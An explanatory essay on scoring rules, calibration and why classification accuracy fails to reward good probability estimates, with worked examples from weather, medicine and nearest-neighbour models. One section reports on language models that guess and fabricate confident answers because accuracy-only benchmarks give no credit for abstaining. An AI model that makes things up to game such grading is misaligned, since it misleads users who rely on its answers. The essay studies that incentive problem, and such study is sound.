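# Why classification accuracy does not measure the quality of probability estimates

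## Background: predicted classes, predicted probabilities and ways to score them

A probabilistic classifier is a statistical model that takes the known facts of a case and gives the probability of an outcome, such as rain tomorrow, a malignant tumour or a solar flare. Users often want a yes or no answer, so they turn the probability into one using a threshold, usually one half. They then judge the model by its accuracy, which is the share of these answers that are right.

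Suppose two weather models forecast rain for the same 100 days, and the true chance of rain is 99% on each day. The first model gives a probability of 99% every day and the second gives 55%. Rain falls on 99 of the days. If we count any probability above one half as a prediction of rain, both models are right on 99 days and wrong on one, so accuracy does not separate them. But a builder who needs a dry day to pour concrete would expect about one dry day in the 100 from the first model's probabilities and about 45 from the second's.

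### The true probability and the threshold

Write Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not, and let x stand for the inputs that a model receives about a case. The true probability is the chance of the event given those inputs:

η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x)

Probability estimation aims to find the true probability of an event, which depends on the inputs as well as on the event. For a model that receives only the month, the true probability of rain might be 30% on every day in April. If the model also receives a barometer reading, the same days might divide into two thirds with a 10% chance of rain and one third with a 70% chance. Both sets of probabilities are correct given the inputs used. In *How to show a probabilistic model is better*, Chakraborty, Das and Lavoie (2015) count both ignorance and randomness as sources of this uncertainty. Their example is a model of web clicks that has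 no record of what the user ate for breakfast.

We never observe η, only the outcome, so one dry day cannot refute an 80% forecast of rain. The UK's Met Office used to explain to the public that, over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, one should expect rain on about 80% of them (quoted in the survey *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021).

To turn a probability p into a class, the user picks a threshold and assigns the case to the event class when p is above it. With a threshold of 1/2, the user chooses the more probable class. Other thresholds make sense when a missed event and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The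 usually recommended threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Among 894 women, that threshold put 578 in the high-risk class, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and 316 in the low-risk class, of whom 296 had a benign one. Accuracy was therefore (414 + 296)/894, or 79%. It would have been the same whether the model gave a particular woman in the high-risk class a probability of 11% or 95%.

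### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule works on the probability itself, without the cut. It assigns a penalty to each pair of stated probability p and outcome y, and the evaluator averages the penalties over many cases. Two rules dominate practice:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is better on both. A forecast of 0.8 earns the following:

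| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Log score | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |

Any single score owes a good deal to luck, so the quantity to look at is the expected score. If the true probability is η, the expected Brier score of a stated probability p is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = p² − 2ηp + η

= (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

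The last term does not contain p, so the forecast cannot change it. The first term, (p − η)², is zero when p equals η and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest at the true probability. This first term is the excess score, which is how much worse the forecast does, on average, than the true probability would. In the rain example, η is 0.99, so the first model has no excess and the second has an excess of 0.44², about 0.19, on a scale where the worst possible score is 1.

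The expected log score also has its minimum at p = η, where its derivative, −η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p), is zero. The excess over this minimum is η ln(η/p) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − p)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the second rain model, the excess is 0.54.

Since η is unknown, nobody can compute an excess score directly from data. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that models can still be compared without it. The unavoidable term is the same for every model scored on the same cases, so subtracting one model's average score from another's cancels it. The difference estimates how much farther one model is from the true probabilities than the other. They suggest an ordinary paired test to account for sampling noise.

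Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected value. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, while accuracy at a threshold of 1/2 is proper but not strictly proper. Some measures that look reasonable are not proper, such as the absolute error |p − y|. If the true probability is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.32 and a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.20, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating. Van Calster and colleagues accordingly class the mean absolute error of probabilities as improper.

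The log score is also used to fit models. If the cases are treated as independent, the likelihood of a data set under a model is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the observed outcomes. The negative logarithm of that product, divided by the number of cases, is the average log score, or log loss. Minimising log loss is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat maximum likelihood as a special case of estimation by a strictly proper score. Neural networks are commonly trained to minimise the same quantity, under the name cross-entropy.

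Every strictly proper score is best on average when the forecasts are the true probabilities, but two such scores can rank other forecasts differently. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017, including one set from the Korean Space Weather Agency and one from Trinity College Dublin. The error rates were nearly equal, at 27.3% for the Korean forecasts and 27.5% for the Dublin ones. The Korean forecasts had a slightly better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. Their average log score, however, was infinite, compared with 0.587 for Dublin, which can happen only if at least one forecast gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

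### Where the scores came from

American forecasters were attaching percentages to rain by 1920, long before they agreed on how to score them. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau, addressed the problem of forecasters who hedged by issuing whichever forecast would score best, whatever they expected of the weather. Brier's remedy was to score forecasts by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". The original score adds the squared differences for both categories, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern version for two outcomes.

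The logarithmic score dates from about the same time. The statistician I. J. Good presented *Rational Decisions* as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. The paper, published the next year and later reprinted as Good (1992), suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory.

The general theory came afterwards. John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, stated the defining property clearly in 1956, and Leonard Savage made proper scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Savage also showed that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has the form

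S(p, y) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p)

where φ is a convex function, one whose graph never rises above its chords. The penalty is the height of the curve at the outcome above the tangent drawn at the forecast. Put φ(t) = t² and the formula reduces to (p − y)², the Brier score; φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) yields the log score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report whose journal version followed in 2007, proved a rigorous form of this result and extended the theory to forecasts of quantities of nearly any kind.

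### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, an event should happen in 20% of the cases where its forecast probability was 20%. One of the earliest published checks of calibration is a table of rain forecasts from 1920, which Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. This is somewhat more often than forecast, but with only 15 forecasts, chance could easily explain the difference.

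Calibration by itself is a weak requirement. Brier illustrated the new score with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) but could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to state 30% every time. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since rain followed 30% of them, but they are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. On the modern scale they score 0.21, against 0.095 for the ten real forecasts. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.22. The additional 0.01 is the squared difference between 0.2 and 0.3, as expected from the algebra.

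The constant base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, also called resolution, which is the degree to which forecasts separate cases with high event frequencies from cases with low ones. One common measure pairs every patient who has the disease with every patient who does not, and gives the share of pairs in which the model assigned the higher probability to the patient with the disease. For ADNEX, the share was 91%. The measure depends only on the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change it, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. A model can therefore discriminate well with badly wrong probabilities, and the base-rate forecaster is calibrated but does not discriminate at all. Strictly proper scores are sensitive to both poor calibration and poor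 discrimination, and statisticians can split them into a part for each.

A model that gives the true probability in every case is calibrated, but a calibrated model doesn't always give the true probability in every case, and the constant forecaster is an example. Van Calster and colleagues use "strong calibration" for the stricter condition that probabilities match frequencies for every combination of inputs, which they consider unachievable in practice.

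### Probabilities that are too moderate or too extreme

Predicted probabilities are over-smoothed when they are closer to some central value than the true probabilities are, and over-extreme when they are too close to 0 or 1. The rain model that gave 55% instead of 99% is over-smoothed. Other authors call these problems underconfidence and overconfidence, or too little and too much spread.

Descriptions of probabilities with too little spread use different centres. In the medical guidance of Van Calster and colleagues, such probabilities are too close to the prevalence, the base rate of a disease. Silva Filho and colleagues describe an underconfident classifier's predictions as too close to the midpoint of the scale. The two descriptions coincide for an event that happens half the time, but they describe very different errors when the event is rare.

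A simple model of shrinkage makes the difference visible. Let the stated probability be p = (1 − λ)η + λc, where c is the centre and λ is the fraction of the distance by which each probability moves toward it. Now take 10,000 patients and a disease with a base rate of 2%. Five hundred of the patients are at high risk, with a true probability of 21%, and the other 9,500 have a true probability of 1%. With λ = 1/2 the two kinds of shrinkage produce these figures:

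| | True probability | Halfway to the base rate | Halfway to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 high-risk patients | 21% | 11.5% | 35.5% |
| 9,500 low-risk patients | 1% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Implied number of cases | 200 | 200 | 2,600 |

Shrinking toward the base rate keeps the implied total number of cases correct, but it understates the risk of the high-risk patients by nearly half, and the error may be hardest to notice there. The estimates for the low-risk majority barely change. Shrinking toward 1/2 raises every probability below 1/2, which for a rare disease means nearly everyone's, and here it multiplies the implied number of cases by thirteen. At a threshold of 1/2, the probabilities in all three columns classify every patient as "no disease", with an expected accuracy of 98%.

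The choice of centre, the value towards which estimates are pulled, matters in practice when smoothing estimates from small samples. A decision tree sorts cases into groups and uses the event frequency in each group as its probability, so a group of five cases with no event gets a probability of zero, which is too extreme. The Laplace correction adds one imaginary case of each class and gives (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%. If the base rate is 2%, that is seven times the average risk. M-estimation instead adds m imaginary cases in which the event occurs at the base rate; with m = 2, the same group gets 0.04/7, or about 0.6%. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) compared ten methods on data from a 1998 data-mining contest and recommended m-estimation for trees.

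## Why accuracy cannot tell good probabilities from bad ones

Accuracy changes only when a probability crosses the classification threshold. If the Laplace correction raises a decision tree's probability from zero to 14%, accuracy at a threshold of 1/2 stays the same, because both values lead to the prediction "no event".

We can treat accuracy as a scoring rule that gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Statisticians call this penalty zero-one loss, and its average is the error rate. When the event happens, the penalty is 1 for every stated probability up to 1/2 and 0 for every probability above it, so a graph of the penalty is flat except for a jump at 1/2.

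The expected penalty also depends only on which side of 1/2 the forecast falls. If the true probability is η, the expected penalty is 1 − η for any forecast above 1/2 and η for any forecast below 1/2. Forecasts of 51% and 99% therefore have the same expected penalty, whatever η is.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose half of all cases have a true probability of 0.98 and the other half 0.02. Three models all recognise which half a case belongs to, but they attach different numbers to it:

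| | Stated for the high half | Stated for the low half | Accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 98% | 0.1640 | 0.519 |
| Model C | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 98% | 0.0200 | 0.184 |

The two halves mirror each other, so we only need to work out the scores for the high half. The event happens 98% of the time, and model B's Brier score is then 0.4² = 0.16. The other 2% of the time it is 0.6² = 0.36, so the average is 0.98 × 0.16 + 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.164. Model B's log penalty is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 when the event happens and −ln 0.4 = 0.916 when it doesn't, which gives an average of 0.519 with the same weights. For model C, nearly all of the log score comes from the 2% of cases in which the unlikely outcome occurs. The penalty in each of those cases is −ln 0.0001 = 9.21, which adds 0.02 × 9.21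 = 0.184 to the average.

Model A outputs the true probabilities, so no model with the same inputs can have a lower expected score. Model B is over-smoothed and model C is over-extreme. Among 10,000 cases in the high half, the event should fail to happen about 200 times, but model B's probabilities imply 4,000 failures and model C's imply one.

Accuracy would not distinguish the three models even on a larger test set. They predict the same class in every case, so their accuracies are identical on any sample.

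### Is accuracy an improper score?

Statisticians agree that accuracy is flat in this way, but they use different terms for it. The biostatistician Frank Harrell calls accuracy improper in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) call it a "non-strict" proper scoring rule in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, and Dimitriadis and colleagues call it proper but not strictly proper.

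At a threshold of 1/2, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper under the standard definition. It is proper because a forecaster who states the true probability η has an expected penalty equal to the smaller of η and 1 − η, and no other forecast does better. It is not strictly proper because every other forecast on the same side of 1/2 does equally well. Accuracy also meets Harrell's definition of a proper score, which is one that is optimised when the forecast probabilities equal the true ones. In the body of the post, Harrell makes the weaker claim that accuracy is not strictly proper.

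Absolute error is improper in the full sense, since it rewards exaggeration. Under accuracy the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating, but loses nothing either.

Accuracy is an improper score when the threshold is not 1/2 and the evaluator still counts both kinds of error equally. For example, the ADNEX tumour model has a recommended threshold of 10%. If a woman's true probability of malignancy is 30%, an estimate of 30% puts her in the high-risk class, which is wrong 70% of the time, while an estimate of 5% puts her in the low-risk class, which is wrong only 30% of the time. The false estimate therefore has the higher expected accuracy. To make the score proper, the evaluator has to weight the errors to match the threshold, so that a missed cancer counts nine times as much as a false alarm.

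The disagreement over the word matters little in practice, because under either description a model with the highest possible accuracy can give probabilities far from the true ones, as models B and C do.

### Every proper score is a sum over thresholds

Accuracy, the Brier score and the log score all add up classification errors, but they differ in which thresholds they include.

A user deciding whether to predict an event has a loss of c from a false alarm and 1 − c from a miss, where c is between 0 and 1. If the true probability of the event is η, predicting it has an expected loss of (1 − η)c, and predicting no event has an expected loss of η(1 − c). The first is smaller exactly when η is above c, so c is also the best threshold. Each threshold therefore corresponds to a user who weighs the two errors in a particular way. At c = 0.9 a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and at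 c = 0.99 it is 99 times as bad.

Users with different thresholds would rank the three models differently. These are the expected costs per case:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Model B | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Model C | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

At a threshold of 0.9, model B's user fails to act on the high half, because 0.60 is below the threshold, and has five times the loss of model A's user. At 0.99, model C's user acts when not acting would be better, and has twice the loss. Only the first column corresponds to accuracy.

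A proper score combines the costs for all thresholds into one number. The result goes back to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and by Savage in 1971, and Mark Schervish gave it its most general form in 1989. Buja and colleagues derive it for smooth scores in a few lines. Write S₁(p) for the penalty when the event happens and S₀(p) for the penalty when it does not. The expected score is

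η S₁(p) + (1 − η) S₀(p)

If the score is proper, this has its minimum at p = η, so its slope there is zero:

η S₁′(η) + (1 − η) S₀′(η) = 0

Rearranging gives −S₁′(η)/(1 − η) = S₀′(η)/η. Call this common value w(η). The equation holds for every η, so one function w fixes both penalties:

S₁′(p) = −(1 − p) w(p) and S₀′(p) = p w(p)

The slope of the expected score at any other p is then (p − η) w(p). It must not be negative to the right of η, or η would not be the minimum, so w cannot be negative. Finally, set the penalty for a perfect forecast to zero and integrate:

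S₁(p) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, over thresholds c from p to 1

S₀(p) = ∫ c w(c) dc, over thresholds c from 0 to p

The integrals are sums of classification losses. When the event happens, a forecast of p is a miss for every user whose threshold c is above p, and each miss adds a loss of 1 − c. When the event does not happen, p is a false alarm for every user whose threshold c is below p, and each false alarm adds a loss of c. The function w sets each threshold's weight in the total. Schervish's version also allows all the weight to be on one threshold, so it includes scores with jumps, such as accuracy.

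| Score | Weight on threshold c |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (as error rate) | All on c = 1/2 |
| Brier score | The same for every c |
| Log score | 1/(c(1 − c)) |

It is easy to check the last two. With w(c) = 2, the first integral is (1 − p)² and the second is p², which is the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln p and −ln(1 − p). (Some authors use a constant weight of 1 for the Brier score, which halves it and changes no ranking.)

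The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 1/2, about 51 at 0.98 and about 10,000 at 0.9999. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes these weights as even on the log-odds scale, ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is the threshold. On that scale, the thresholds from 1% to 10% together have about as much weight as those from 50% to 92%.

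The excess score is the integral of |c − η| w(c) over the thresholds between the true probability and the stated one, because only users with thresholds in that gap make a different decision. For accuracy, the excess is zero unless the gap contains 1/2, which it does for none of the three models. In the high half, model B's gap runs from 0.60 to 0.98 and includes the thresholds of many possible users, while model C's runs only from 0.98 to 0.9999. The Brier score gives model C's gap an excess of 0.0004, but the log score gives it 0.086 because it weights thresholds near 1 heavily. Those weights also affect what a model learns when fitted by log-likelihood.

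In this representation, a score is strictly proper exactly when it puts some weight on every interval of thresholds, however short. Accuracy is not strictly proper because it puts all its weight on the threshold 1/2 and none on intervals that exclude it.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend looking at each threshold separately before adding up the costs. They plot twice the average cost at each threshold and call the result a Murphy curve. Its height at 1/2 is the error rate, and the area under it is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's at every threshold, that forecaster does better under every proper score. In the solar flare data, the curve for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts lies below the curve for the Korean forecasts at every threshold. The American forecasts had a lower error rate, 20.5% compared with 27.3%, but error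 rates alone could not have shown that they were also better for users with thresholds other than 1/2.

### What accuracy misses in practice

In a simulated example by Harrell, the wrong model has the highest accuracy. Of the 400 subjects, 57% have the event. The true log-odds of the event are 0.04 × (age − 50), plus 0.75 for men. At age 50, the probability is 50% for a woman and 68% for a man, so sex matters a good deal. Harrell fitted four logistic regressions, using age alone, sex alone, both, and neither. The likelihood ratio test, which is based on the log score, showed that both variables were important, and so did the measure of discrimination that compares pairs of subjects. But the model with age alone had the highest accuracy, so judged by accuracy, adding sex made the predictions worse. The model with no inputs, which predicted the event for everyone, was right for 57.3% of subjects,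 only slightly less often than the model that used sex alone.

The true probabilities help explain how this can happen. They cross 1/2 at age 50 for women and at about 31 for men. A model with age alone has to use one cutoff for both sexes, somewhere in between. If the cutoff is 41, the fuller model predicts a different class only for men between 31 and 41 and women between 41 and 50. These people all have true probabilities between 41% and 60%, so the better prediction is right only slightly more often than the worse one. If 80 of the 400 subjects are in these groups, the fuller model should classify about 8 more of them correctly. But the standard deviation of that difference is about 9, so the worse model would have higher accuracy by chance in roughly one sample in six.

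The log score uses all 400 subjects, including the many whose probability changes without crossing 1/2. With equal numbers of men and women, the estimated effect of sex in a sample this size would typically be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. An analyst who chose variables by likelihood would almost certainly keep sex in the model, but one who chose them by accuracy could easily drop it.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret when one outcome is much more common than the other. Harrell mentions analyses that reached an accuracy of 0.97 on data where 98% of cases had the event. Predicting the event every time would have been more accurate. Harrell's *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) gives the example of a sample with 1,000 diseased patients and 1,000,000 healthy ones, in which a classifier that calls everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time.

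Some analysts respond by discarding most of the healthy patients until the two groups are equal in size. The classifier then makes more varied predictions, but its probabilities no longer apply to the original population. Keeping one healthy patient in 1,000 multiplies the odds of disease by 1,000, so a patient with a 50% probability under the new model has a true probability of about 0.1%.

Despite these problems, accuracy remains the usual measure in much of machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. These were ICML, a large general conference on machine learning; FAccT, on fairness and accountability; and CHIL, on health. Among the papers with binary classifiers, the shares reporting each measure were as follows:

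| | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

The most common measure at CHIL was the area under the ROC curve, the usual name for the pairwise measure of discrimination, which appeared in 78.8% of papers. Flores and colleagues report that fewer than 15% of papers used Brier scores and fewer than 5% used log loss.

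The accuracy figures are probably sound, since a second, stronger model confirmed the overall pattern and the human reviewers who checked a handful of papers found the reports of accuracy reliable. The figures for proper scores are less certain because the first model had to choose its final answer from a fixed list that included mean squared error and cross-entropy but not the Brier score. Also, in one paper the reviewers checked, the squared error was arguably a training loss and not a measure of the finished model.

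That last ambiguity reflects the common practice of training models with log loss or squared error, both strictly proper scoring rules, and then choosing between the trained models with a measure that uses a fixed threshold. Flores and colleagues attribute accuracy's popularity largely to convenience and its acceptance among reviewers.

### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is the right measure when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the decision is a fixed yes or no, and nobody will see or use the probability. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy equals 1 − 2R, where R is the average loss from decisions when each error has a loss of 1/2, so the most accurate model is the best one in this case. Models A, B and C are equally good for a user in this situation, and a score that separated them would measure something the user does not need.

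*Classification vs. Prediction* recommends classifiers for tasks such as reading printed characters, where each case has one right answer and the inputs nearly always reveal it. A person who scans a page wants the letters and may have no time to consider which ones were uncertain. By contrast, two patients with identical records can easily have different outcomes.

There is also a statistical argument for concentrating on one threshold. A simple model may find the cases where the true probability exceeds 1/2 even if it cannot match that probability everywhere. Buja and colleagues show that fitting a separate model for each threshold can never do worse, in total, than fitting one model for all of them. If only one threshold matters, it makes sense to fit for that one. They suggest doing so with strictly proper scores that put most of their weight near the chosen threshold, because accuracy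 is too unstable to maximise directly.

The two errors are seldom equally bad, which weakens this defence. Flores and colleagues discuss criminal sentencing, where William Blackstone's maxim prefers ten guilty people going free to one innocent person suffering. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or 91%. Benjamin Franklin's version, with a hundred guilty people, implies 99%. In a survey about burglary cases, American law students' median answer was five to one, or 83%. None of these thresholds is close to 50%, and no single one would satisfy everyone. If the threshold is fixed at a value other than 50%, the appropriate measure is the cost-weighted error at that threshold. If users have different thresholds, they need the probability.

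### Grading language models by accuracy

Most tests of language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, also report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. On these tests, a model can instead respond "I don't know", but the usual grading gives this no credit, the same as a wrong answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading encourages models to make things up. Declining to answer always scores zero. If a finite list of possible answers includes the right one, at least one answer on it must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer scores more than zero on average. A random guess at an unknown birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher on average than an otherwise identical model that declines to answer.

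They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A deduction of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75% and 9 points above 90%. Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0. It also has a single threshold, but at zero confidence, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

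*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later paper by the same team, shows the effect on two OpenAI models. Both took SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, once in its ordinary form and once with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
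|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. It therefore scored lower in the ordinary test because it left more questions unanswered, not because it had less knowledge.

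The same paper tested a simple way to reduce false answers on four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, in Google's case from 71% to 61%. But it raised all four scores when one point was deducted for each error, in Google's case from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who compared only accuracy would therefore reject a method that improves the score when errors are penalized.

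Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its instructions suggested marking an unhelpful answer lower than a fair one containing false statements. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) examined four leading tests and found that none rewarded declining to answer. Better models would not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

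Confident errors are common. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. It is harder to establish how much of this comes from the grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate them by experiment. The SimpleQA results show that accuracy favours a model that guesses, but not how much less a model would guess if its developers had used another score throughout training.

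*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the explanation altogether. It argues that a language model produces likely continuations of text and has no internal means of telling whether it knows a fact, so better grading could change the model's style but not its tendency to make things up. In the paper's experiments, false answers disappeared only when a separate program checked each claim against a store of facts and blocked those that failed.

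The SimpleQA figures count against the strong form of this argument. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered without being told to guess. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the test but gained only about 6 percentage points in accuracy, which implies that it was right on roughly 9% of the additional questions. It had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, so it must have had some usable information about which of its answers were likely to be right. That information was far from complete, since 57% of its answers were wrong even when it could abstain.

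## How over-smoothed probabilities can still classify well

Model B lost no accuracy by giving 60% where the true probability was 98%, but its probabilities were invented for the example. A real model estimates probabilities from a sample of past cases, and another sample would lead to different estimates. In *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, Friedman (1997) worked out how these estimation errors affect the yes-or-no answers. The analysis helps explain why crude methods often classify as well as sophisticated ones, and why choosing a model by its accuracy can favour over-smoothed probabilities.

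### Squared error is bias squared plus variance

The nearest-neighbour method, for example, estimates the probability of an event in a new case by finding the k training cases with the most similar inputs and taking the share of them in which the event happened. If k is 21 and the event happened in 15 of those cases, the estimate is 71%.

Take one case with true probability η, and imagine repeating the estimate with many training samples of the same size. Let μ be the average of the estimates and σ their standard deviation. The average squared error of an estimate p̂ is then

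average of (p̂ − η)² = (μ − η)² + σ²

The difference μ − η is the bias, the part of the error that stays the same from sample to sample. The second term, σ², is the variance, which comes from differences between samples. The squared bias and the variance add up to the excess Brier score, averaged over samples.

Suppose η is 0.7, and the 21 nearest cases are so similar that their true probabilities are also 0.7. The estimate has no bias, and its standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3/21) = 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. With about 600 neighbours, many will be less similar. If their average probability is 0.55, the bias is −0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.02, so the squared error rises to 0.023.

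### Classification error depends on the side of 1/2

At a threshold of 1/2, the lowest possible expected error is the smaller of η and 1 − η. An estimate on the wrong side of 1/2 raises the error to the larger of the two, an increase of |2η − 1|, so

expected classification error = min(η, 1 − η) + |2η − 1| × P(wrong side)

Only P(wrong side) depends on the model. To calculate it, Friedman treats the estimates as normally distributed, which is often reasonable because many methods average over a number of cases. This gives

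P(wrong side) = Φ(b/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and

b = μ − 1/2 if η is below 1/2, and b = 1/2 − μ if η is above 1/2

Friedman calls b the boundary bias. Its size is the distance between the average estimate and 1/2. It is positive when the average estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of 1/2, and negative when they are on the same side. The true probability affects b only through which side of 1/2 it is on.

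Here are the two estimates from the example:

| | 21 neighbours | About 600 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Squared error | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Boundary bias | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Chance of the wrong side | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Classification error | 30.9% | 30.2% |

The estimate from 600 neighbours is less accurate as a probability but classifies better, because its standard deviation has shrunk even more than the distance between its average and 1/2.

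Less variance helps only when the boundary bias is negative. If the average estimate in this example were 0.45, the estimate would fall on the wrong side of 0.5 69% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 99% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.02. The same applies to bagging, which averages many versions of a model fitted to resampled data. Friedman notes that bagging can make a good classifier better and a bad one worse. Domingos later reached a similar result without the normal approximation in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. He found that variation between training samples raises the error on cases the model usually gets right and, with two classes, lowers it on cases the model usually gets wrong.

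Researchers have tried to split classification error into a bias and a variance that add up, as they do for squared error. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) finds these attempts useful but none as simple or satisfactory as the squared-error decomposition, and turns to Friedman's result for the two-class case. In that result, bias and variance interact, so the effect of each on classification depends on the other.

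### Shrinking toward an average of 1/2

Friedman describes over-smoothing with the shrinkage formula from the background section, using the share of events in the training sample (the average outcome) as the centre:

estimate = (1 − a) × true probability + a × average outcome

The fraction a, written λ there, may differ from case to case.

Suppose the inputs fully determine the outcome, so that the true probability is always 0 or 1, and half the cases are events. If a is 0.8, the estimates are

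0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the non-events

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for the events

The model classifies every case correctly, but its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. Giving 1/2 for every case would score 0.25, and perfect probabilities would score 0, so by this measure the model achieves only about a third of the possible improvement over giving 1/2 every time.

When the average outcome is 1/2, the formula implies that

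estimate − 1/2 = (1 − a) × (true probability − 1/2)

Smoothing therefore moves the estimate closer to 1/2 but never past it, as long as a is below 1. The boundary bias stays negative, and smoothing usually also reduces the variance, so classification can improve even while the probability estimates get worse.

### Why tuning for accuracy chooses more smoothing

Friedman tested this in a simulation where only one of 20 inputs matters. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the event happens exactly when the first input is at least 1/2. Half the cases are events, and a perfect model would make no errors. For each size of training sample, Friedman found the number of neighbours with the lowest squared error and the number with the lowest classification error:

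| Training cases | Best squared error | Neighbours | Best classification error | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.165 | 10 | 0.165 | 57 |
| 800 | 0.120 | 14 | 0.060 | 417 |
| 3,200 | 0.099 | 17 | 0.029 | 1,651 |
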